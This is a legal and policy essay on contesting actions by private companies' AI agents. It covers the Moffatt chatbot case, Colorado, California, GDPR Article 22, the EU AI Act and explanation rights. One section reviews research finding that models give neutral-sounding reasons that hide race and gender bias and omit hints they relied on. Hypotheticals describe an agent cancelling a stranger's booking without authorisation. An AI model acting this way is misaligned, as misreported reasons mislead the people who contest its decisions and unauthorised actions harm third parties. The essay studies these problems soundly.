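In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the difference.

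British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treated the dispute as one of negligent misrepresentation. For this tort, Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue or misleading.
- It had made the statement carelessly.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- This reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

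A post on Barry Sookman's blog, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the ruling as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. In an email to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though probably the first of many. The ruling does not bind other courts.

Moffatt was in a much better position than many people whom agents affect. Moffatt was owed a duty of care as a customer, and had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and a loss that was easy to calculate. Even so, Moffatt did not receive the money until about 15 months after booking, and many people would have given up before then. The passenger has none of these advantages. The agent gave her no information to rely on, and she has no contract with the company that ran it. She may have a claim against the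 airline, or against the company under some other tort, but she would first have to identify the company.

Contract law can be even less help, because the company writes the contract. In *Mercola.Com, LLC v. Google, LLC et al*, a federal court dismissed claims over a terminated YouTube channel because the terms allowed YouTube to remove the content and ruled out damages. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) again rejected a YouTuber's contract claims, including one based on the site's own suspension terms. In his blog post *YouTuber Loses Account Suspension Case Again*, Eric Goldman calls that lawsuit futile, "like dozens before it". MetLife's clause would also have defeated Potvin's claim if contract law had been his only protection.

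Getting evidence is another obstacle. Stewart reviewed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they had at least some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 in which they had none. The gap almost certainly reflects which cases people bring, as Stewart acknowledges. Stewart's coding may also widen it, because borderline cases counted as partial access if challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is easier when the system has done something obviously wrong. In six cases against online platforms, challengers had full access but still lost because Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from many claims, shielded the companies.

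*Moffatt* offers one useful way to handle missing evidence. Air Canada submitted nothing to show what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning he assumed that the airline had no evidence to contradict Moffatt's figure. A reviewer could do the same when a company fails to produce an agent's log, which would give companies a reason to keep one.

### Speed, scale and opacity

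*Moffatt* supports the first half of the third step, that a company does not reduce its responsibility by using software instead of an employee. It is less clear whether the company then owes more process.

The speed of AI agents is the best reason to think that the case for due process applies to private companies. An agent can cancel a passenger's booking before she can object, and an appeal may not recover her seat. Companies therefore have a reason to add a check before actions that nobody can reverse.

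A single fault does more harm at scale, but it is also easier to find. Stewart points out that an algorithm can make identical decisions in thousands of cases, which leaves a pattern. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained a $365,000 settlement from the tutoring company iTutorGroup after output data showed that its hiring software screened out older applicants. No applicant could have seen that pattern from their own rejection alone. Scale is therefore a reason mainly to monitor decisions in bulk, and only secondarily to give each person a hearing.

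An agent's actions could be easier to reconstruct than an employee's, because a harness can record every tool call, while people forget and invent reasons afterwards. The argument from opacity is therefore weaker than it looks, even though, as Stewart notes, lawyers can question a human decision-maker under oath but not an algorithm.

Companies often cannot easily find out why an AI system refused a customer, according to *The Contestability Gap* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co. They keep the reasoning trace for the engineer on call, and store the inputs and policy rules separately. Someone investigating a refusal three weeks later has to combine several logs, some of which may have expired. Running the same prompt again usually gives the same answer, so the customer learns nothing new. These are record-keeping problems, which a company can fix without understanding how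 its model works.

### Cost, trade secrets and gaming

Companies also have practical objections to due process: it costs money, it could expose their technology, and dishonest people could abuse it.

Fair procedure requires much less than a courtroom hearing, which would be a serious expense if every affected person could demand one. In *Boermeester*, a student expelled by a private university argued that it should have let him question witnesses at a live hearing. The California Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the university had to give him notice of the charges and a meaningful chance to respond, but that private organisations have the first say in how to do this.

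A company can also match the procedure to the stakes, much as the *Mathews* test does. tianpan.co suggests sorting decisions by how easily someone can reverse them and how much harm a mistake would do. A user who gets a bad document summary doesn't need an appeal because they can ask for another summary, but a customer who is refused a refund needs a way to appeal. The Biden White House's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) also called for human review in proportion to a system's effect on people's rights and opportunities.

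Suppose an agent cancels 100,000 bookings a year and it costs $15 for a person to review one. Reviewing every cancellation in advance would cost $1.5 million. If the company reviews a cancellation only when the customer complains, and 2% of customers do, it would pay $30,000. Adding an advance review for the 5% of cancellations that it cannot undo would cost another $75,000, bringing the total to $105,000, or $1.05 per cancellation.

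Stewart argues that companies also benefit from due process because challenges reveal defects. This is true of errors that cost the company money, but it has less reason to look for errors that save it money, such as wrongly refused refunds. Self-interest is therefore not enough to ensure that companies provide due process.

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than companies tend to suggest. Stewart proposes a right to test a system without seeing inside it. A rejected loan applicant could change one figure in her application, resubmit it and see whether the decision is different. For riskier systems, licensed representatives would run the tests. This suits a credit score better than an agent, because rerunning an agent on live systems could cancel a second booking. The company would need to recreate the original situation in a copy where the agent could do no harm. But many disputes over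 agents do not involve the model. The passenger needs to know who authorised the cancellation and for which booking, which is hardly a trade secret.

The risk of gaming is the strongest of the three objections. The law firm WSGR describes a lawsuit by the streaming site Twitch over bot accounts it was trying to ban. If a site had to warn each account in advance and explain how it was detected, the operators could use the explanation to build bots that are harder to detect. People can also misuse complaints against others. In the YouTube case Goldman describes, the YouTuber alleged that the site had failed to deal with abusive copyright notices.

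Companies can limit due process where fraud is a real risk. A site could suspend a suspected bot at once and hear the appeal afterwards, state the rule the account broke while withholding the detection signals, and limit repeated appeals. Companies might then label every case as possible fraud, but an outside reviewer who can see the withheld evidence would make that harder.

### Four types of right to contest

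*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes how Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest along two axes. A contestation rule sets the details in advance, such as what a notice must contain and how long each side has to respond. A contestation standard gives people a right to contest but leaves the details to later decision-makers, who may include the company itself. A right is substantive if the law also specifies the grounds on which a person can win, and procedural if it sets up a process without specifying grounds.

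| | Procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | US copyright takedowns: the law sets the steps for notices and counter-notices | US credit-card billing disputes: the law sets deadlines and lists the errors that a customer can dispute |
| **Standard** | The EU right to contest certain automated decisions: the law leaves most details open | The EU "right to be forgotten": the law gives grounds for removing search results, but leaves much of the process to search engines |

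The Fair Credit Billing Act sets precise deadlines for billing disputes. According to Redo's guide for merchants, *The Fair Credit Billing Act, and your warning*, a customer has 60 days from the first statement with the error to dispute it. The card issuer must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days.

Rules are easier to enforce than standards, but they go out of date sooner as technology changes. Standards let a company design the process by which people challenge it. A purely procedural right still lets a company hear a complaint, apply its own policy again and reject it.

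For agents, the most useful combination would be fixed deadlines and a short list of substantive grounds for appeal. "Nobody with authority over my booking approved this" is a good candidate, because a passenger can claim this without knowing anything about the model, and the company can check it against its records.

### An internal appeal unit and an outside body

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes two levels of review for complaints against private companies. A person would first appeal to a unit inside the company that is structurally separate from the rest of it. If still dissatisfied, they could go to an ombud (an independent complaints official), a tribunal or a regulator.

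Under Abiri's design, the company could not choose which cases the reviewers hear or withhold the record from them. Deadlines would be short and public, and a company could not reject an appeal by failing to answer it. Reviewers could reverse the outcome or order compensation. A public register would show how appeals had changed outcomes and rules, which could reveal the kind of repeated error that stayed hidden in Australia's Robodebt appeals.

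The outside body is there because companies can set up procedures that look fair but change little. Abiri's example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts. The board has made Meta more transparent, but its reliance on Meta has limited its independence and access to data.

Abiri judges procedures largely by whether people accept them as rightful, which is a weakness of the proposal because acceptance is a poor test of whether a procedure corrects mistakes. Abiri cites survey research from China in which legal form alone, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made policies, even online censorship, seem more legitimate to respondents. A company could likewise make its appeals more popular with courteous letters and still get the same cases wrong, so regulators would need to check a sample of decisions against the evidence. Abiri has not tested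 the design or estimated its cost, and an outside tribunal may be too expensive for $30 disputes.

The table applies the argument to the main tools of due process.

| Tool | Does it transfer? | What it means for a company running an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to a customer | Intact | The company has her contact details and can message her when the agent acts |
| A chance to respond in writing | Intact | She sends her account and evidence to a reviewer |
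| A duty to follow one's own rules | Intact | California already imposes it on organisations that owe fair procedure |
| Notice to a stranger | With changes | The company may be unable to reach her, so the airline or another business must pass on the notice |
| Reasons | With changes | The company gives the facts and the authority for the action, but may withhold fraud signals |
| Record | With changes | Scattered engineering logs become one action record that lasts as long as the right to appeal |
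| Hearing before the action | With changes | A person checks serious actions that nobody can reverse; other cases get review afterwards |
| Neutral reviewer | With changes | A separate internal unit comes first, then an outside body |
| Standard for deciding the appeal | With changes | Benefits law supplies criteria to a claimant; here the company must publish its own or a statute must set them |
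| Back payment | With changes | The company restores what the agent changed or compensates for it |
| Questioning adverse witnesses | No | An agent cannot testify, though tests with changed inputs can do part of the job |
| Public comment on new rules | No, for most companies | Abiri would require public involvement in rules for the most powerful systems |
| Constitutional claim | No | The state-action rule blocks it, so the duty must come from statute or common law |

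## Which legal rights reach private AI agents

Several legislatures have imposed procedural duties on companies that automate decisions. These laws were written mostly with scoring and screening software in mind, so whether they cover an AI agent depends on what the agent did and whom it affected.

| Law | Who has the right | What triggers it | What the person gets | Who enforces it | From when |
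|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | People refused something important in a listed field | Software materially influenced the decision | Notice, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable | The attorney general only | January 1, 2027, though a court order delays enforcement |
| California privacy regulations | Residents dealing with larger businesses | A significant decision in a listed field without human involvement | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | The state privacy agency and the attorney general | January 1, 2027 |
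| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Anyone whose personal data the decision uses | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Usually human intervention and a chance to contest, if the decision is allowed at all | Data protection authorities and courts | May 25, 2018 |
| UK data protection law, as revised | The same | The same, where no person was meaningfully involved | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a chance to contest | The data protection regulator and courts | February 5, 2026 |
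| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions in listed high-risk fields | A company relied on a high-risk system's output | An explanation, but no review | National authorities | August 2, 2026 on paper, probably December 2, 2027 in practice |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms, including the self-employed | Software made or supported a decision about their work | An explanation, a review, and correction or compensation | National authorities and courts | National laws due by December 2, 2026 |

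### Colorado's listed fields

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The new act dropped the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, mandatory risk management programmes and impact assessments, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. It kept notice, correction and a limited right to human review.

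Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a person can ask for review if three conditions hold:

1. A company made a "consequential decision" about her in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits.
2. The output of automated software materially influenced the decision, meaning that it was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome.
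3. The outcome was adverse, such as a refusal, a termination or much worse terms.

Businesses mainly dispute the second condition. Under draft rules of October 6, 2026, the state would presume that an output influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. A company could rebut this, for example by showing that its reviewer had independently examined substantial other information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. That is true, but only the company knows how its reviewer worked, so it makes sense to require the company to produce the evidence.

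If the three conditions hold, the company must describe the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days, and explain how to correct inaccurate data. It must provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act defines meaningful human review in some detail, but not this phrase. A company could therefore argue that review costs too much for low-value decisions made in large numbers, the kind companies are most likely to give to agents.

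The attorney general's proposed rules would narrow that argument. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the rules list factors for judging commercial reasonableness and presume in some cases that a company must provide review. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the August draft applied this presumption to severe, irreversible denials of basic human needs.

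The act has large exclusions even within its listed fields. It covers work only if the work creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a delivery driver who works as an independent contractor has no right to review when a platform's agent closes his account. The act also excludes advertising, search, content moderation and technologies used for fraud prevention. Most of its duties do not apply to health-care providers and insurers covered by federal health privacy law, except in employment decisions.

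### Who can enforce the Colorado act

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. If a company refuses someone a review, that person cannot sue under the act but keeps any claims under other laws. If the violation can be fixed, the attorney general must generally give the company 60 days to fix it before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The 60-day requirement expires in 2030.

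The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the attorney general's work on the act in its first fiscal year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Crenshaw also quotes the attorney general's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and one applicant's ignored request is unlikely to qualify.

A lawsuit has delayed even this much enforcement. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on April 9, 2026 to block the 2024 act, arguing among other things that it violated the company's freedom of speech, and the US government joined on xAI's side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces the order that a federal magistrate judge issued on April 27 at the parties' request. It has two parts that matter here:

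- xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.
- The attorney general may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also covers legislation replacing the 2024 act in the same session, and it is not limited to violations by xAI.

Suppose Colorado adopts its rules on December 20, 2026. xAI then has until January 17 to file. If the court rules on April 1, the attorney general can act only on violations after April 15. A lender that ignored a request for review in February would break the law, but nobody could ever penalise it under the act. The court might lift the order sooner if xAI dropped the case. EPIC thinks the new act may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot. The docket showed no injunction request as of mid-November.

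Colorado's attorney general must adopt the rules by January 1, 2027. The attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* invited comments until October 26, the day of a public hearing. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare. The Chamber wants the first duties under the rules to begin at least a year after the rules are final.

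### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's rules are regulations under its consumer privacy law. The whole package took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), Colorado's rules have no size threshold, while California's apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households a year, or earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. A small start-up running a hiring agent could therefore have duties in Colorado but not in California.

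California's trigger is also narrower than Colorado's. The software must "substantially replace" human decision-making, so the rules don't apply if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. In Colorado, the same business might still have to provide notice and review because the output influenced that person.

Where California's rules apply, they can give people stronger rights. A business must normally let people opt out of an automated decision before it is made. The business can choose instead to offer an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision, and this duty is not limited to what is commercially reasonable. Most businesses will probably prefer appeals, because only people who are unhappy with a result will appeal, while an opt-out requires a second process for everyone who asks.

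Job applicants lose much of this benefit through one exception. A business does not have to offer them an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software only to assess their ability to do the job and if the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Applicants can still ask how the software produced its output and how the business used that output. California's privacy agency and attorney general enforce these rules, and individuals cannot sue over them.

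### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to decisions in any field that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. It prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

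Companies could avoid Article 22 if "decision" meant only the last step. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan and sends the score to lenders. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument on December 7, 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also pointed out that on SCHUFA's reading, neither company would have had to explain the score to the applicant, because the lender did not know how it was calculated and SCHUFA would have had no duty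 to say. Later rulings have dealt with what such an explanation must contain.

The ruling matters for agents because companies often divide a task between software and an employee. A supplier whose agent ranks job applicants may be making the decision under Article 22, even if someone at the employer sends the rejections. But the court did not define how much reliance on the software is enough. An employer who reads every application and sometimes departs from the ranking has a good argument that the ranking is only advice.

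### Newer rules in Britain and the EU

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company no longer needs a contract, consent or a specific law to make most significant decisions automatically, though strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. For all of these decisions, the company must tell the person about the decision, let her respond, and let her obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so the rules still apply if an employee's only role is a token click.

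Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision and the role a high-risk AI system played in it. The listed high-risk fields include hiring and credit scoring. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not include a right to have the decision reviewed, so the person must seek a review under the GDPR.

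In 2026 the EU postponed until December 2, 2027 the rules that classify systems in these fields as high-risk, and the duties that go with them, including a stop control. Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026 because it is in a different chapter. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for identifying them do not yet apply. An applicant rejected this winter could try to invoke Article 86, but would be unwise to depend on it.

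The Platform Work Directive gives the strongest rights, but only to platform workers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, so an AI agent may recommend closing a courier's account but may not close it. Workers can ask for a review of a significant decision, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate the worker.

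EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Where a country has missed the deadline, a worker generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform.

### Four agents under these laws

| What the agent does | Colorado | California | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a job applicant | Review if commercially reasonable | Access to information, but often no appeal | Probably a right to contest | Probably a right to contest |
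| Cancels a stranger's flight booking | None | None | Arguable | Arguable |
| Closes a support case | None, unless it affects access to a listed field | Usually none | Only if the effect is legal or serious | Only if the effect is legal or serious |
| Edits a stranger's software project | None | None | None | None |

Suppose an employer's agent ranks 400 applications and a recruiter reads only the top 20. The applicant in 200th place has a good case almost everywhere, because no person looked at her application. In Colorado, she has a case because the ranking materially influenced the outcome. In the EU, she can cite SCHUFA and argue that the recruiter drew strongly on the ranking. The exception is California, where the rules cover the decision but the employer can refuse an appeal if the agent assessed only her ability to do the job and did so properly.

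The passenger whose booking someone else's agent cancelled has no right in either American state, because neither state's law lists travel. She has a stronger but uncertain claim in Europe, because cancelling a contract is a standard example of a legal effect and the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in SCHUFA. The start-up running the agent could reply that it never made a decision about her, since its agent was trying to change its client's trip and cancelled the wrong booking. It could also argue that the client's click to confirm was human involvement, but that argument is weak if the client saw only a lower price and not whose booking the agent would cancel.

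If Article 22 does apply, the cancellation was probably unlawful from the start, because the start-up had neither a contract with the passenger nor her consent. She could complain to a regulator or claim compensation, but the article grants a right to human intervention only for lawful decisions. The British version is looser but would give her that right directly, so it is more useful to her if she wants someone to restore the booking quickly.

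Whether Colorado's act covers an agent's decision to close a support case depends on what the case was about. The act excludes "customer service triage" unless it materially influences access to something in a listed field. A shop's agent that closes a complaint about an $80 refund is therefore outside the act. A bank's agent that closes a complaint and leaves a customer locked out of her account may be covered, since the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would count checking accounts as a financial service. The act would not apply if the bank had locked the account through its fraud controls.

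In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR covers an agent's decision to close a case only if the effect on the customer is serious enough. Closing a complaint usually doesn't change the customer's legal position, because she can still sue for her refund. But an Amsterdam court held in 2021 that Article 22 covered the ride-hailing company Ola's automated deductions from drivers' earnings. An agent's final refusal to pay money owed to a customer under a contract might therefore also be covered, even if the amount is small.

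None of these laws covers the software project. Suppose a company's coding agent has permission to change a volunteer's open-source project and deletes a function that other programs need. The volunteer may lose a weekend repairing it, and users may suffer greater losses. But the agent made no decision about a person, and Article 22 would not apply merely because the volunteer's name appears in the project's records. It might apply if the agent had banned him from a platform where he earned his living.

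### General law or a new right

These cases fall outside the laws for different reasons. Colorado's definition of a consequential decision includes an "action", but the passenger is not covered because travel is not on the law's list of fields. Adding fields would not help the volunteer, because nobody made a decision about him. In Europe, a small loss may not be serious enough to qualify. The laws therefore protect people mainly when a company judges them, although an agent can also harm someone while carrying out an ordinary errand.

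One can reasonably argue for leaving the rest to general law. Contract, tort and consumer law apply whatever technology a company uses, and the Colorado act provides that using automated software is no defence to liability under other laws. Rules for a particular industry can also work better than rules for AI. For example, EU law gives passengers fixed compensation when an airline denies them boarding on a booked flight without good reason, whether a clerk or a program removed their names.

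A right to contest every action would also be unworkable. A coding agent can make hundreds of changes in a day, and people would ignore the notices if each change produced one. Colorado's experience is also a warning, because the legislature replaced its more ambitious act before anyone could use it.

But general law mostly offers compensation after the fact, to people who can identify whom to sue and prove what happened. Even if the passenger can do both, courts in many places are reluctant to make a careless stranger pay for purely financial losses. The volunteer could try to sue under the main US computer-misuse statute, but it generally requires intentional access without permission, and a private lawsuit usually requires at least $5,000 in losses. He would probably meet neither requirement. Neither person can make the company check its records and correct the mistake this week.

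It would be better to close part of the gap with a duty that depends on what the agent changed. If an agent changes or cancels something that another person controls, such as a booking, an account or a file, without that person's permission, they should be able to require the company running the agent to identify itself, preserve its records and have someone reconsider the action. The company would owe them this only if they complained, so it would have to do little about the hundreds of harmless changes beyond keeping records. The duty would cover the passenger and the volunteer, and leave the shop's refund to consumer law.

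Such a rule would need careful drafting for open-source projects, which invite strangers to propose changes, and for people who run agents at home. Its cost is also unknown. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has not published a quantitative estimate of what its much narrower rules would cost businesses. A legislature considering a wider duty should produce such an estimate first.

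## What an affected person must be told

A company's duty to reconsider what its agent did does not help someone who does not know about the action or cannot find the company. An affected person may need three kinds of information: notice that an agent did something that affects her, identification of who answers for the agent and how to reach them, and an explanation of why the agent did it.

Suppose the airline emails the passenger to say that a travel start-up's AI agent cancelled her booking on March 3, and gives her a reference number and an address for complaints. She can reply that she never authorised the start-up to change her booking, even if she doesn't know why the agent cancelled it. Without the email, she would not know there was anything to object to. If the email left out the start-up's name, she would not know which company to object to.

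The notice would be useful even if it did not mention AI, because the affected person can object to a cancellation whether a person or a program made it. But if she knows an agent was involved, she knows to ask for logs rather than an employee's recollection.

Explanations matter more when a company has judged someone. A rejected job applicant can't say that she never authorised the decision. She can ask the employer to look again, but unless she knows why she was rejected, she may be unable to show the serious possibility of error that should trigger a review.

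### Four kinds of explanation

| Kind | Example from the cancelled booking | Use in an objection | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule applied | The agent may cancel a client's booking if it finds a cheaper one | She can argue that the rule is unfair or does not cover her | She may not know how the agent applied it |
| The facts relied on | The start-up's records listed the booking as its client's | She can compare them with what she knows | Some facts, such as a fraud score, mean nothing to her |
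| A counterfactual | If the fare had been $50 lower, the agent would have left the booking alone | She can object if the factor should not have mattered | It may be true and irrelevant |
| The agent's own account | The agent writes that it removed a duplicate booking | It may point to a mistake | It may not match what produced the action |

The facts are usually the best place to start, because the affected person often knows them better than the company does. The passenger can disprove the start-up's record with her ticket. If she also knows the rule, she can work out what the agent should have done.

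### What a counterfactual leaves out

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the data that would have changed the outcome. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. She then knows one way to succeed next time, but not whether the refusal was a mistake.

Let x be the data the bank used and f the system that turned it into a decision. Let x* be the true facts and g the rule the bank should have applied. The decision was wrong if

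f(x) ≠ g(x*)

The counterfactual gives the applicant different data, x′, for which the system would have approved the loan, so it informs her only about f. To show an error, she also needs to know something about x* or g. Aisha, the mortgage applicant, knew her true debt-to-income ratio, which is part of x*. Kenji, the job applicant, could object because g should not depend on race.

Sometimes a person also needs expert knowledge. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model places at high risk of chronic fatigue. The hospital tells him that the model would have put him at lower risk if he were not vegan. That explanation makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that often leaves people with too much iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. He can make this argument only if he understands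 the link between diet, iron and fatigue.

Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, so a company can leave out those that would help the person object. Checking every possibility also takes a lot of work, because characteristics must be tested in combination. Huang and Grote point out that a model might still reject a woman who is not white if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if both were. If a company should ignore n yes-or-no characteristics, it has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

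Huang and Grote would let people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, with help from a case worker who knows the field and the law. They limit the number because unlimited queries could let someone copy the model or infer private information. This proposal, like Stewart's proposed right to test a system, suits loan and hiring decisions better than agents' actions. Case workers would also be too expensive for most small disputes.

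### The agent's own account

A language model can easily produce a fluent explanation of anything it did, so companies will be tempted to send these explanations to people who complain. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually drove the model's output. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the information in the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning. If the reasoning is unfaithful, the model can bypass it and go straight from the prompt to the answer, though the written reasoning may still look plausible.

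In a dispute, a model's stated reasons may not reveal what influenced its decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' stated reasons sounded neutral and gave no sign that race or gender had played a part. Neutralising the models' internal representations of race and gender usually reduced the gap to less than one point, which is good evidence that they had influenced the decisions.

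*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a bias in the other direction in salary estimates. In a test on 300 résumés with otherwise identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter. The same change rarely significantly affected how warm or assertive the candidate sounded in the models' written rationales. An applicant who saw only the rationale would probably not have noticed the difference.

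Models are also poor at producing counterfactuals about their own decisions. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models to predict, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000, and then to change the data to flip the prediction. They tested each answer by giving the changed data to the same model in a fresh session. In the income task, 97% of the changes worked, but many were far larger than necessary. In a similar house-price task, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the largest house in the dataset. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the income answers flipped the prediction. An applicant who followed such advice could easily be refused again.

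Other research is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that seeing a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports earlier findings that models trained to reason step by step are substantially more faithful than others. But *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment in which such models relied on a hint yet mentioned it less than 20% of the time. These findings are compatible because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still leave out the one factor that a person could complain about.

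According to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent's working notes from a long rebooking may therefore be better evidence of how it decided than its stated reason for giving a résumé a low score, because it could score the résumé without any written reasoning. The hiring and prediction experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

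An agent's own account should therefore carry more weight as evidence against the company than for it. If the agent writes that it cancelled a duplicate booking and the passenger had only one booking, that should be enough to start a review but not to decide the case, because the account may be invented. If the agent gives an innocent reason, the company should not be able to dismiss the complaint on that basis, because researchers keep finding that agents can leave out the real reason.

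A company can test the model's explanation by changing the factor it presents as decisive, a method described in *Position* (2026). Here, the company would remove the duplicate marking in a safe copy of the booking system and run the agent again. If the agent still cancelled the booking, the marking was not the whole reason. The company should test the explanation the model wrote at the time rather than a new one, because a model's explanations can vary between identical runs (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

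### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

European law already requires some companies to accurately explain the process they used. In the Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

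An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The decision was final, but the company gave her no further information, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling accepted this. A second Austrian court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice held that a person subject to a solely automated decision with serious effects can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company also cannot refuse to explain because the system is complex. If the real result differed from the one it reported to her, it must explain how it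 reached the real one.

The word "actually" in this standard matters for AI agents because a company that sends a model's plausible account of itself without checking its accuracy would probably fall short.

The Court said that the explanation is mainly meant to help the person contest the decision. It also said that the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual as sufficient, but a counterfactual is poorly suited to that purpose if the fault lies in the data or the rule. People also have a separate right to see their personal data and check that it is correct. Someone who uses both rights is much better placed to contest the decision than someone who receives only a counterfactual.

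Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court did not order the company to give the woman its formula, but it did not let the company withhold everything either. Austria could not keep a law that generally refused access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. This compromise is fair but slow. The woman still had no proper explanation more than five years after winning her case.

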